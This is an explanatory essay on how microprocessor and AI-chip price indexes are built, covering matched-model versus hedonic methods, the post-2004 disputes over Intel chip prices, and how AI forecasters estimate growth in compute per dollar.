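# Microprocessor price indexes and forecasts of AI computing costs

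## How the price of computing power is measured

A microprocessor, or central processing unit (CPU), is the chip that runs a computer's programs. A microprocessor price index tracks the price of these chips over time. Building one is difficult because the chips on sale this year are rarely the same as those sold five years ago, and they usually do more. To tell whether computing has become cheaper, researchers have to separate the part of a price difference that reflects a better product from the part that is a change in price for the same quality.

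Government statisticians need to track the price of computing power to measure inflation and output. Forecasters of artificial intelligence need to track it because training an AI system takes a vast amount of computation, and many forecasts use developers' expected spending to estimate how much computation they will buy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes one such model, published by Davidson in 2023, whose inputs include the decline in hardware costs, gains in training efficiency and the rate at which AI can replace human researchers. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a web tool that converts a spending path in dollars into computation, assuming that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate.

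Estimates of how fast computing power per dollar grows depend on how chip prices are measured. For some years, official US figures suggested that chip prices had almost stopped falling, while other measures showed them still falling steeply. In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) treat the official slowdown as a puzzle, since processors kept improving throughout. Both sets of figures come from respectable methods that are simple enough to work through by hand.

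### Price indexes and quality

The IMF's *Producer Price Index Manual* defines a price index as a measure of the average percentage change in a set of prices over time. The index is usually set to 100 in a base period, so a later value of 80 means that prices have fallen by 20 percent on average. The official American index for chips is part of the Producer Price Index (PPI), which tracks the prices that domestic producers receive for what they sell. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects prices for about 50,000 items a month, according to *Producer Price Indexes*, a chapter of its methods handbook. In essence, it divides each item's current price by its earlier price and averages the ratios, giving more weight to products that bring in more revenue.

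This works well for goods that stay the same. When a good changes, statisticians need its quality-adjusted price, also called the constant-quality price, which excludes the effect of changes in what the product can do. The conventional method is to subtract what the improvement cost the producer from the new price. If a carmaker adds a part that costs $200 and raises the price of the car by $300, only $100 of the rise counts as inflation.

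The Bureau of Labor Statistics points out that high-technology firms often introduce products that are better than the old ones and also cheaper to make, so a chip's production cost is no guide to the value of its improvements. When no valuation is available, the agency may have to assume that quality accounts for the whole difference in price between the old item and its replacement, in which case the switch does not change the index.

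### Two chips, two indexes

A matched-model index averages the price changes of products that sellers offer unchanged in two successive periods. Because it compares each product only with itself, it does not have to put a value on differences in quality.

In a hypothetical market, chip A costs $300 and scores 100 on a performance test in both year one and year two. Chip B goes on sale in year two, also for $300, and scores 150. The matched-model index includes only chips sold in both years, so it tracks only chip A and shows no change in price. Yet the newest chip cost $3 per point of performance in year one and $2 in year two, a third less.

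Now change one thing, and suppose that the maker cuts chip A to $200 when chip B appears.

| | Year one | Year two, A stays at $300 | Year two, A cut to $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of chip A (score 100) | $300 | $300 | $200 |
| Price of chip B (score 150) | not yet on sale | $300 | $300 |
| Price per point, newest chip | $3.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| Matched-model index | 100 | 100 | 67 |

When chip A's price falls from $300 to $200, the matched-model index falls by a third, which is correct even though the calculation leaves out chip B. Few people will pay $300 for chip A when chip B offers 50% more performance for the same price, so in a competitive market chip A's price should fall until both chips cost $2 per point of performance. The index then captures chip B's improvement through the discount on chip A. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), in *Measurement of "Computer Software and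 Accessories" Inflation*, describe the same mechanism for software, where price cuts on old versions stand in for the features of new ones.

A matched-model index of chips therefore works if sellers mark down old models, but fails under static pricing, the practice of leaving a chip's price unchanged until its maker replaces it. Adams and Sawyer (2024), in *Hedonic Price Indexes under Static Pricing*, point out that a strict matched-model index would then stay constant however much the new models differed in price or quality. They give real pairs of Intel chips, much like A and B, in which such an index would miss the newer chip's improvements. Intel listed its i3-2100 at $120 from early 2011 until it dropped the chip in early 2013. The replacement, the i3-3210, had the same number of cores (the separate processing units on a chip) and the same amount of fast on-chip memory, but it ran a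 little faster, drew 55 watts instead of 65, and cost $117. In 2017 the i5-7400 replaced the i5-6400 at the same price, $182, with a base speed of 3.0 gigahertz instead of 2.7.

### Hedonic indexes

The main alternative is to compare different chips after all, and to let the market put a value on the differences. A hedonic index comes from a regression, a statistical fit, of price on performance or features. A time variable in the regression captures the price change that remains once quality is held fixed. For two successive years, in its simplest form:

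ln P = α + β ln S + δD + ε

Here P is a chip's price and S its performance score. D equals 0 for prices from the first year and 1 for prices from the second, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. The coefficient β measures how steeply price rises with performance across the chips on the market, and δ is the change in log price between the two years for a chip of given performance. The index changes by e^δ − 1, so a δ of −0.223 means a decline of 20 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses the same kind of equation for its microprocessor series, with a list of features in place of the single score. Its *PPI Modifies Hedonic Quality Adjustment for Microprocessors* (2024) explains that since January 2024 BLS has also multiplied e^δ by a small correction, because an average of logarithms does not convert back exactly into an average of prices.

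A regression can capture the improvement from chip A to chip B, but its result depends on which chips it includes. These two chips alone are too few to estimate β. Both cost $300 in year two, so a regression on their prices alone would put β at zero, as if buyers placed no value on performance. Suppose instead that a wider range of chips shows price rising in proportion to score, so that β is 1. If the regression counts both chips equally in year two, the index falls by about 18 percent, because chip A's stale price partly offsets the lower quality-adjusted price of chip B. If it counts only newly introduced chips, the index falls by the full third.

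The choice of quality measure matters at least as much. Quality can be measured by performance, such as the time a chip takes to run a set of programs, by specifications such as clock speed and core count, or by both. Byrne and his co-authors prefer measured performance because, they argue, users buy output rather than specifications. In *Measuring Moore's Law*, Flamm (2020) replies that many specifications also affect what a chip costs to make, so they belong in the equation even if performance is measured perfectly. Much of the gap between the competing hedonic estimates comes from this choice.

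### From price declines to doubling times

Economists usually quote an annual percentage decline in price. People who write about AI more often quote a doubling time, the number of years until a dollar buys twice as much computing. The two are easy to convert. If the quality-adjusted price falls by a fraction d each year, then after t years it stands at (1 − d)^t of its starting level, and a dollar buys 1/(1 − d)^t times as much. Setting that equal to 2 and solving for t gives the doubling time:

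T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − d)

A decline of 20 percent a year gives 0.693 / 0.223, or about 3.1 years. (The denominator is simply −δ from the regression above, if one ignores the BLS correction.)

People often confuse the percentage fall in price with the percentage rise in price-performance, which is the computing performance per dollar of purchase price. In the two-chip example, the price of a point of performance fell by 33 percent, which is the same as a 50 percent rise in price-performance.

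The usual unit of performance for AI is FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations (additions or multiplications of numbers with a fractional part) that a chip can perform each second. A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip originally designed for drawing images that performs many simple calculations at once. An AI accelerator is a chip built or mainly sold for AI work, such as a data-center GPU or Google's TPU. Most of the compute-per-dollar series that AI forecasters use divide a chip's FLOP/s by its price.

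### What people mean by Moore's law

Disputes about chip prices tend to turn into disputes about whether Moore's law is over, and the phrase covers at least four different trends: in the number of transistors on a chip, the cost of a transistor, the speed of a processor, and the computing performance that a dollar buys. (Transistors are the tiny switches that make up a chip's circuits.)

The transistor count is the measure closest to Moore's original. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, started from a cost curve. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and package over more of them, but too many components lead to more defective chips, so at any time there is a number that minimizes the cost per component. That number was about 50 in 1965, and Moore estimated that it was doubling every year and would reach 65,000 by 1975. In 1975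 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years. Tuomi, in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, observes that he also switched, without saying so, from the chips with the lowest cost per component to the most complex chips that could be made. Later writers claimed that processing power doubled every 18 months, and then that the price of computing power halved every 18 months. Moore himself said, "I never said 18 months." Tuomi argues that each extension is a separate empirical claim, which may be true or false independently of the others.

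The cost of a transistor follows from a piece of accounting that Flamm sets out:

cost per transistor = (processing cost per area of silicon) × (area of silicon per transistor)

Each new technology node, or generation of chip manufacturing, traditionally cuts the width of the smallest feature by 30 percent. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is about 0.5, each transistor needs about half the area. If processing a given area costs the same as before, the cost of a transistor halves with every node. It therefore falls by 21 percent a year if a new node arrives every three years, and by almost 30 percent a year if one arrives every two years.

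The result depends heavily on the assumption about processing cost. In *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015), the lithography specialist Chris Mack wrote that manufacturing cost per area had risen about 10 percent a year over the previous decade, while area per transistor had shrunk about 25 percent a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so the cost of a transistor fell by 17 or 18 percent a year. If manufacturing cost per area had instead risen by a third each year, transistors would have kept shrinking without getting cheaper. The number of transistors per chip could still have grown, because manufacturers can also make bigger chips.

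For a long time, chips got faster as their transistors shrank. Under a rule named after the IBM engineer Robert Dennard, a transistor made 30 percent shorter could switch about 40 percent more often per second and use half the power. Clock speeds stalled around 2003 and 2004 because chips that ran any faster gave off more heat than ordinary cooling could remove. Transistors kept getting smaller and cheaper on the usual two-year schedule, and chipmakers used them to add cores. Extra cores speed up a program only as far as programmers can split it into parts that run at the same time. If a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, no number of cores will make the program more than ten times faster. The benefits of Moore's law therefore more or less ended for users running a single program that was hard to split, but continued for users with many independent jobs.

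Computing performance per dollar is the version that matters to someone with a budget, and it mixes engineering with business. Leaving aside costs other than manufacturing, a chip's price is the number of transistors times the cost of each, times the markup, which is the ratio of selling price to production cost. Dividing by performance gives:

price per unit of performance = markup × cost per transistor ÷ performance per transistor

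The number of transistors cancels out. A better design can lower the price of performance even if the cost of a transistor stays the same, and a price war can lower it without any technical progress. A seller without serious competitors can keep most of the savings from cheaper transistors. Flamm's benchmark is that producers pass on a fall in cost one for one under perfect competition, and may pass on more or less otherwise. A quality-adjusted price index measures the combined result of all three terms, so a slower decline in the index is not enough to identify which of them changed.

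## Why microprocessor price indexes diverged after 2004

Until about 2004, the main microprocessor price indexes all showed quality-adjusted prices falling by 40 to 50 percent a year. The indexes diverged as Intel, the dominant maker of processors for personal computers, stopped marking down its older chips. Intel publishes wholesale list prices several times a year for chips sold in trays of 1,000. Byrne and colleagues found that every desktop chip introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within four quarters. The share fell to about 60 percent for chips introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent for those introduced from 2010 to 2012. Later cuts were rarer still. Adams and Sawyer compared successive quarters from 2016 to 2019 and found that at least one continuing chip changed price in only 27 percent of the comparisons.

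Intel may really have adopted static pricing to earn more from its older models. Or it may have kept cutting prices for large computer makers through private discounts while leaving its list prices flat. Outsiders can't tell which, because Intel does not release the actual selling price of each chip. It did give discounts; Byrne and colleagues cite a report that put its rebates to Dell at $4.3 billion for 2003 to 2007.

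A matched-model index is inaccurate whether or not there were hidden discounts. Static pricing distorts it for the reasons already given, and any hidden discounts would mean it also uses the wrong prices for the old chips.

### A performance-based index

Byrne and colleagues therefore built a hedonic index from 177 Intel desktop chips, about half of those on the market, for which they could find SPEC scores. A SPEC score is a processor's result on timed software tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, a non-profit organization. For each pair of adjacent years they estimated

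ln P = a + b ln SPEC + δD

where P is the list price and D again marks the second year. They then chained the yearly changes together. Estimating each pair separately allows b, the value that the market puts on performance, to change over time.

They used only the first four quarterly prices of each chip, an approach meant to work whether Intel was hiding discounts or its prices were static. If Intel gave larger hidden discounts as chips aged, early list prices are the closest to what buyers paid. If prices were static, old chips became poor value and presumably sold badly, but a regression without sales figures would give them as much weight as popular new ones.

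| Average annual price change, percent | 2000–04 | 2004–09 | 2009–13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPEC score, early prices (preferred index) | −42 | −46 | −42 |
| SPEC score, all prices | −40 | −42 | −27 |
| Technical features, early prices | −41 | −18 | −14 |
| PPI | −48 | −26 | −6 |

Compounded from 2004 to 2013, the annual rates imply that quality-adjusted prices fell by a factor of about 190 under the preferred index and about 6 under the PPI.

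The third row of the table uses seven technical features, including clock speed, number of cores and power draw, instead of the SPEC score, and most of the fast decline after 2004 disappears. Byrne and colleagues attribute this to clock speed, which had tracked performance closely until it stalled. Their feature-based regression implies no improvement in the quality of Intel's chips between 2010 and 2013, although SPEC scores kept rising. They find it more plausible that the features miss real improvements than that chips stopped improving. By 2017 the Federal Reserve Board was using an earlier version of their index for the years after 2006, so two US agencies were working with very different chip prices.

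The preferred index has weaknesses too. After 2003 the estimates of b lie between about 2 and 4. At 2.6, a chip that is 10 percent faster counts as worth 28 percent more, so modest gains in performance produce steep falls in quality-adjusted price. This also complicates comparisons with FLOP/s per dollar. The average for 2009–13 depends heavily on the regression for 2010 and 2011, which gives a fall of about 64 percent, compared with about 22 percent for 2012 and 2013. Without the 2010–11 step, the average would be about 32 percent a year.

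The chips with SPEC scores were not typical either. Their average launch price fell from $511 in 2000–04 to $210 in 2010–13, while that of other desktop chips fell only from $198 to $170. Byrne and colleagues checked for bias by computing a matched-model index for each group, and found that the two indexes moved alike. But they also argue that this kind of index no longer picks up the improvement in new chips, so the check is reassuring for the early years but not very informative for the later ones.

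### Flamm's feature-based index

Flamm used the same Intel price lists and came to the opposite conclusion. His regressions cover 1996 to 2014, and each compares two consecutive lists, including every desktop chip on them. They control for about a dozen features, such as clock speed, cores, memory and power draw. They also include a separate intercept for each chip architecture, the basic design shared by a family of chips.

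| Annual price change, percent | Dec 2001–Apr 2004 | Apr 2004–Jan 2006 | Jan 2006–Jan 2009 | Jan 2009–Nov 2010 | Nov 2010–Jul 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flamm's hedonic index | −49.6 | −9.6 | −35.4 | −13.3 | −3.5 |
| Flamm's matched-model index | −48.9 | −10.7 | −31.5 | −6.2 | −2.3 |
| PPI | −47.1 | −25.2 | −29.0 | −10.7 | −4.2 |

The pause from 2004 to 2006 came when Intel's Pentium 4 design reached its clock-speed limit. Prices started falling quickly again around mid-2006, when its successor, the Core 2 Duo, arrived. After 2010 the decline almost stopped.

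Flamm thinks the steady 42 percent most likely results from omitted variables, the features that affect a chip's production cost. He illustrates this with an artificial market in which the price of every type of chip falls by $10 between two periods. A regression that controls for those features gives a fall of $10.22, while one that controls only for speed gives a fall of $75.24.

The error comes from omitting a "turbo" feature that adds little speed but a lot of cost. The regression attributes part of that cost to speed, so it estimates that each unit of speed adds $4.13 to the price, when a faster clock adds only $4. Every chip in the second period runs 500 units faster, so the regression predicts prices about $65 too high, which makes the quality-adjusted price appear to fall more than it did.

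This shows that the bias can arise, but not that it is large in the real data, or even that it runs in this direction. The artificial chips cost about $8,600 on average, so an error of $65 is less than 1 percent of the price. If the omitted feature had added a lot of speed at little cost, the regression would have understated the decline.

He also argues that SPEC scores add almost no information to a good list of features. Five features, together with each chip's architecture, account for about 99 percent of the variation in SPEC scores. But the weight of each feature differs a lot from one test to another. A regression on features can adjust as people start running different kinds of programs, whereas a single score fixes the mix of programs in advance.

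Flamm also tested whether Intel had begun to discount aging chips privately after 2006. He collected internet retailers' prices for 163 Intel desktop chips between 2000 and 2010 and related them to Intel's list prices and the age of each chip. If retailers' prices reflected such discounts, they should have started to drop further below list prices as chips aged. He found no such change, because retail prices had flattened along with list prices.

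Byrne and colleagues reply that the test cannot detect discounts to large buyers, since Intel could have charged small customers the posted price while charging big computer makers less. Flamm thinks the two markets are linked, because computer makers resell surplus chips to distributors and retailers, but he accepts that his result is not direct proof. His retail data also stop in 2010, just before list prices became flattest. The test makes static pricing more likely, at least for smaller buyers, but it does little to defend the matched-model method, which fails under static pricing.

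### Adding features to the performance score

Sawyer and So (2018), in *A new approach for quality-adjusting PPI microprocessors*, ran the two approaches on the same data. Both worked at BLS. Using SPEC scores alone and early prices, they reproduced the fast decline, at 45 percent a year for 2009–13. They then changed the controls for quality:

| Controls for quality | Annual price change, 2009–13 |
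|---|---|
| SPEC "speed" score | −45% |
| SPEC "rate" score | −30% |
| Both scores and seven features | −9% |

The speed score measures how quickly a chip finishes one task, and the rate score measures how much work it completes when running several tasks at once. The difference matters for chips with many cores. Sawyer and So compare three Intel chips with two, four and eight cores, priced at $117, $339 and $999. Their speed scores are nearly the same, at 73, 71 and 72, but their rate scores rise from 132 to 183 to 328.

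I find this the most damaging evidence against the preferred index.

When buyers pay for extra cores, a speed score cannot account for one chip costing almost nine times as much as another. The mix of chips in the sample shifted toward cheaper models, and such a shift can appear in the regression as a fall in price. However, Byrne and colleagues had reported very similar results with either score.

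Sawyer and So also ran a regression for each of the 512 possible combinations of the nine variables. The average decline was 14 percent a year, and the regression that used only the speed score gave the steepest decline. That result is an outlier, but the average deserves little weight because the combinations overlap heavily and many leave out important variables.

The nine-variable version fits prices much better, but its coefficient on the speed score is negative in every pair of years, which would mean that buyers pay less for a faster chip. Such results are common when the variables are closely related. They need not bias the estimated price change, but they make it less precise. For 2010–11, the speed score alone gives a fall of 66 percent, while the nine-variable version gives a fall of about 10 percent, with a margin of error that includes zero.

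### What the architecture intercepts absorb

Flamm's separate intercepts create a different problem by preventing a new architecture's arrival from directly affecting the estimated price change. Suppose Intel launches an architecture whose chips have the same listed features and prices as the old ones but run 20 percent faster. Buyers now get more for their money. But the new architecture has its own intercept, and all its prices come from the later of the two lists, so the intercept absorbs whatever is different about the new chips' price level. The regression can estimate the price change only from architectures on sale in both periods, which consist largely of the same chips at the same list prices. The index therefore behaves much like a matched-model one.

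Without the intercepts, a regression could count the higher price of a better design as inflation. But the intercepts also exclude the gain when a better design sells at the old price, and under static pricing much of the progress takes that form.

The results fit this account fairly well. Flamm expected his hedonic and matched-model indexes to be close, because the two formulas give the same answer when no chips enter or leave the market. But when prices are static, close agreement may mean that the hedonic index is also missing improvement in new chips. From January 2009 to July 2014, his hedonic index fell by about 7 percent a year and his matched-model index by about 4 percent, so the regression did pick up some of that improvement.

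Most of the gap with the preferred index comes from using a list of features instead of a single performance score, not from the intercepts. The other two feature-based estimates do not use those intercepts, and they still show declines of only 14 percent and 9 percent a year for 2009–13.

### The current official method

BLS has since replaced the matched-model method for these chips with hedonic estimation. *PPI Introduces Hedonic Price Estimation for Integrated Microcircuits Indexes* (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2018) describes the new method, which took effect for desktop processors in January 2018. BLS extended it to server processors that July, according to a separate notice (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2018). By the time of the January 2024 correction for averaging logarithms, the agency was also using it for notebook processors.

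The method is a compromise between the two camps. Each quarter, BLS runs a regression on data from two adjacent quarters for desktop chips no more than 15 months old. The equation always includes a performance score, which comes from PassMark, a maker of benchmarking software. BLS chooses the other features by cross-validation. It fits each candidate equation to nine-tenths of the data, uses it to predict the prices in the remaining tenth, and repeats this with different splits. It then keeps the equation with the smallest errors. In the first quarter of official use, BLS selected cores and threads (the streams of instructions that a chip can handle at once) and estimated that prices rose 0.71 percent.

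Cross-validation protects against choosing equations that fit the data only by chance. But it selects the equation that best predicts individual prices, which is not necessarily the one that most accurately measures how prices change over time.

Sawyer and So applied the method to earlier years and found an average decline of about 11 percent a year from 2009 to 2017. Had BLS used it for desktop chips at the time, the PPI for microprocessors would have fallen 39 percent in total, compared with 31 percent in the published series, which ended in 2015. They concluded that the PPI probably understated the decline, "but not dramatically so."

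Adams and Sawyer later tested several hedonic formulas on simulated markets with static pricing, based on real Intel chips from four pairs of quarters between 2012 and 2017. In every simulation, the matched-model index showed no change, while the hedonic indexes fell by about 1 to 4 percent a quarter. Multiplying these rates by four would exaggerate the annual decline, because Adams and Sawyer picked quarters in which many chips entered and left the market. Their regression on the real data for late 2017 shows that new chips cost about 27 percent less than continuing chips with the same features and PassMark score. This supports Byrne and colleagues' basic complaint about indexes that follow only old chips.

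Among the hedonic formulas, the simple kind that BLS uses had the smallest errors in samples of realistic size, but those errors were still large. In the late 2017 simulation, the typical error was 1.1 percentage points, compared with a true quarterly decline of 1.6 percent. In the 2014 simulation, assuming no price change usually came closer to the true rate than any of the hedonic estimates did. "True" here only means the result of a chosen formula on a very large sample, and Adams and Sawyer say that no formula is uniquely correct.

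Every formula in the simulations uses the same features and the same PassMark score. The simulations therefore compare ways of running the regression but don't show how best to measure quality. Differences in how quality is measured account for most of the gap between 9 and 42 percent.

Benchmark scores allow a rough check without a regression. According to Adams and Sawyer, the average PassMark score of Intel chips priced between $200 and $299 rose from 3,484 in early 2009 to 11,221 in late 2019. At a roughly constant price, the cost of a unit of performance therefore fell about 10 percent a year, close to the 11 percent from the BLS method. This calculation assumes that twice the performance is worth twice as much to buyers. If it is worth more than that, the quality-adjusted decline was faster. For the years after 2009, a decline of around 10 percent a year looks better supported than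 either 42 percent or the 3 or 4 percent in Flamm's index, but a different performance measure could plausibly raise the estimate to as much as 30 percent.

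## How AI forecasters measure compute per dollar

AI forecasters usually plot chips' FLOP/s per dollar over time and fit a growth rate. They rarely regress price on quality. Their measure is still a quality-adjusted price index, but inverted, and it depends on much the same choices as the CPU indexes: which chips and prices to use, how to measure performance, how to weight each chip, and whether to adjust for inflation. Published doubling times for GPUs range from about a year and a half to about five years, and much of that range comes from these choices.

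### Cheapest chips and typical chips

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, estimated in *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017) that the price of the cheapest computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years, compared with every 4 years over the previous quarter century. The official CPU index showed a similar slowdown.

Its follow-up, AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020), estimated how long a tenfold fall in price would take at recent rates for three kinds of arithmetic. It would take about 17 years for single-precision operations, which use 32-bit numbers, and about 10 years for half-precision operations, which use less precise 16-bit numbers. It would take about 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-adds", which multiply two numbers and add a third in one step. Neural networks rely heavily on fused multiply-adds, and in 2017 Nvidia began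 adding circuits called Tensor Cores to its GPUs to speed them up.

AI Impacts based these estimates on the prices that sellers on Amazon, Newegg and eBay charged between 2011 and early 2020, converted to 2019 dollars with the consumer price index. For each period of ten or thirty days, it discarded the cheapest 5 percent of the data, to remove one-off bargains, and kept the lowest remaining price per FLOPS. The index therefore follows the best deal generally available, regardless of how many people bought at that price. Unlike launch prices, it reflects price cuts on old chips. It also reflects price rises unrelated to technology, such as the one in 2017 that AI Impacts attributes to cryptocurrency miners. It is unknown whether companies buying in bulk paid similar prices.

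Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (2022), published by the research organization Epoch AI, tracks the typical GPU instead. It fits a line through 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021, using 32-bit performance and giving each model equal weight. Price-performance doubled every 2.46 years, or grew 33 percent a year. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (January 2025) still quoted this figure, rounded to 2.5 years.

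For the same 32-bit arithmetic, AI Impacts's tenfold fall in the price of computing over 17 years means that compute per dollar doubles every 5.1 years, more slowly than Epoch AI estimates. Part of the gap comes from method. Using launch prices shortens the AI Impacts doubling time to about 3.8 years. When Epoch AI kept only the GPU with the best price-performance in each month, its own doubling time rose to 2.95 years. Differences in the chips and years covered may explain the rest.

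Epoch AI also found a doubling time of 2.07 years for 26 GPUs that researchers had used for machine learning. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.54 to 3.13 years, so the difference from other GPUs could be due to chance. The faster trend could also partly reflect laboratories choosing better GPUs over time, which is why Hobbhahn and Besiroglu preferred the 2.5-year figure.

### Number formats

16-bit computing got cheaper much faster than 32-bit computing. AI Impacts suggested that 16-bit computing might be "catching up", as designers gave more of each chip's area to 16-bit circuits. Anyone who can use 16-bit numbers benefits from such a gain, but it ends once those circuits fill most of the chip.

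The same issue affects a much larger study of the chips that AI developers use. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Kenneth Flamm, who built the feature-based CPU index, is a co-author. The study uses launch prices without adjusting for inflation, and its price analysis omits about a third of the GPUs for lack of reliable prices. Performance per dollar grew 31 percent a year for 32-bit arithmetic, close to the 2022 estimate, and 41 percent a year for 16-bit arithmetic.

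Nvidia's GPUs had no dedicated 16-bit hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used 32-bit performance for the earlier chips. The new hardware and then the Tensor Cores raised 16-bit performance roughly tenfold. Spread evenly over 18 years, a tenfold gain equals about 14 percent a year, so a good part of the 41 percent may come from a change that designers cannot repeat.

Comparing chips that use different number formats produces much higher rates of improvement. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, is the claim that performance rose a thousandfold between 2016 and 2024. It compares the P100's 19 trillion 16-bit operations per second with the B200's 20,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The B200 figure also relies on sparsity, a shortcut that doubles peak speed when at least half the values in the data are zeros. Del Sozzo and colleagues argue that the trend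 is no guide to the future because formats cannot keep shrinking.

Epoch AI deals with the problem in its 2026 series by using Total Processing Performance, a measure that also appears in US export controls:

Total Processing Performance = peak operations per second × bits per number

Counting in trillions, a chip that performs 1,000 16-bit operations per second scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, the same as one that performs 2,000 8-bit operations per second. Halving the number of bits therefore raises the score only if speed more than doubles. Without sparsity, the B200 in the Huang's law comparison scores 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 and the P100 scores 19 × 16 = 304, so the gain is about 130-fold instead of a thousandfold.

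This weighting is a judgment about quality, like the choice between SPEC scores and technical features. A developer who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit training without losing accuracy got twice as much done, but the measure does not count that gain. It also leaves out memory, including bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip and its memory. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory bandwidth per dollar grew at most about 8 percent a year. For programs that spend most of their time waiting for data, price-performance has improved far less than any FLOP/s series indicates. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which compares chips for running trained models and accounts for memory and communication between chips.

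### Weighting by sales

The 2026 series from Epoch AI has estimates of how many of each chip were sold, which the CPU researchers lacked. It covers 24 AI accelerators from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divides the combined performance of all the chips sold by total spending on them in constant 2025 dollars, so old chips drop out as buyers stop buying them.

Inflation-adjusted performance per dollar grew 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation became dominant. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on November 5, still gives 49 percent. The unadjusted rate is 45 percent, which is a fairer comparison with the CPU indexes or the 41 percent from Del Sozzo and colleagues.

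| Series | Chips | Prices | Performance | Weights | Inflation adjustment | Annual growth in price-performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2020 | Retail GPUs, 2011–20 (16-bit from 2015) | Online sellers' prices | Peak FLOP/s | Cheapest offers only | Yes | 14% (32-bit), 26% (16-bit), 58% (16-bit multiply-add) |
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–21 | One per model | Peak 32-bit FLOP/s | Equal | None stated | 33% |
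| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data-center GPUs, 2007–25 | Launch prices | Peak FLOP/s | Equal | No | 31% (32-bit), 41% (16-bit) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI accelerators, 2023–25 | Estimated purchase prices | Peak operations × bits | Spending | Yes | 49% |

A ratio of totals can mislead because it changes when buyers switch between chips, even if no chip gets cheaper. The H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for export under US restrictions, delivers about a third as much performance per dollar as the H100. It accounted for 11 percent of spending in early 2025 and none by the end of the year, and that drop alone raised the average. Google's TPU v6e delivers more than three times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB200, partly because Epoch AI prices it at what Google pays to have it made. A shift in spending toward such chips would look like faster technical progress.

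Epoch AI assigns each chip a single price for its whole life, apart from small cuts for the H100 and H200, so its series would miss any later discounts. The GB200's performance per dollar rises only from 1.72 to 1.76 times the benchmark in a year, entirely because of the inflation adjustment. Nearly all the measured progress comes from new chips replacing old ones, and a matched-model index of the same data would show very little progress.

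The number-format problem recurs with the newest chip. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, Nvidia's B300 performs about 14,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second but only 4,500 trillion 8-bit ones, so it scores 56,000 in 4-bit arithmetic and 36,000 in 8-bit. Epoch AI puts the GB300, which uses this GPU, at roughly 200 times the performance of the P100, which fits the 4-bit score much better. The GB300 accounted for more than half of spending in the last quarter of 2025, so scoring it on 8-bit arithmetic would cut the gain in average price-performance since early 2023 from about 2.5-fold to about 2.1-fold.

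Over a longer period, growth by the same measure is also about 49 percent a year, based on Epoch AI's estimate that the GB300 is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 was at its launch in 2016. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) implies a lower figure. It found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months while their hardware cost rose 1.9-fold a year, so performance per dollar grew about 33 percent a year.

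### Performance per dollar as a hedonic index

The AI series are closer to the hedonic CPU indexes than they look. Take the regression that Byrne and colleagues ran for each pair of years, with S for the performance score:

ln P = a + b ln S + δD + ε

Least squares, the usual way to fit such an equation, makes the errors average zero within each year. Averaging the equation over each year's chips and subtracting the first year from the second therefore gives

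δ = Δ(mean ln P) − b Δ(mean ln S)

The quality-adjusted price change is the change in average log price minus b times the change in average log performance. If b equals 1, this is the change in the average of ln(P/S), the log of price per unit of performance, which is the negative of log performance per dollar. A compute-per-dollar series is therefore a hedonic index in which the forecaster sets b to 1 instead of estimating it.

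Setting b at 1 means that a chip twice as fast is worth exactly twice as much. This is reasonable for someone buying large amounts of training compute, since two chips can replace one that is twice as fast if the work splits well and the connections between chips are fast enough. Someone buying a desktop computer cannot combine two slow processors like this and may pay a large premium for speed.

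Byrne and colleagues estimated that b was close to 1 for each pair of years through 2002–03, and between 2.1 and 4.0 afterwards. If average prices stay the same and performance rises 20 percent, the quality-adjusted price falls 17 percent when b is 1 and 38 percent when b is 2.6.

Their 42 percent annual decline for 2009 to 2013 therefore means that the price of a chip of given quality halved every 1.3 years, with quality valued at what desktop buyers seemed to pay for it. It does not mean that operations per dollar doubled every 1.3 years, although the usual conversion formula gives that figure.

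The paper's other figures allow a rough calculation with b set to 1. The average list price of new Intel desktop chips fell 11 percent a year from 2000 to 2013. The chips' average SPEC score rose about 41 percent a year before 2004 and 29 percent a year after.

- 2000–04: 0.89 ÷ 1.41 = 0.63, a fall of about 37 percent a year per unit of performance
- 2004–13: 0.89 ÷ 1.29 = 0.69, a fall of about 31 percent a year

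This is a rough calculation that Byrne and colleagues do not report. It uses the same price decline for both periods, and some of that decline came from a shift toward cheaper models. If prices were flat, the second figure would be 22 percent. The PassMark scores that Adams and Sawyer collected for chips in a fixed price range, which also amount to b = 1, imply only about 10 percent a year for 2009 to 2019.

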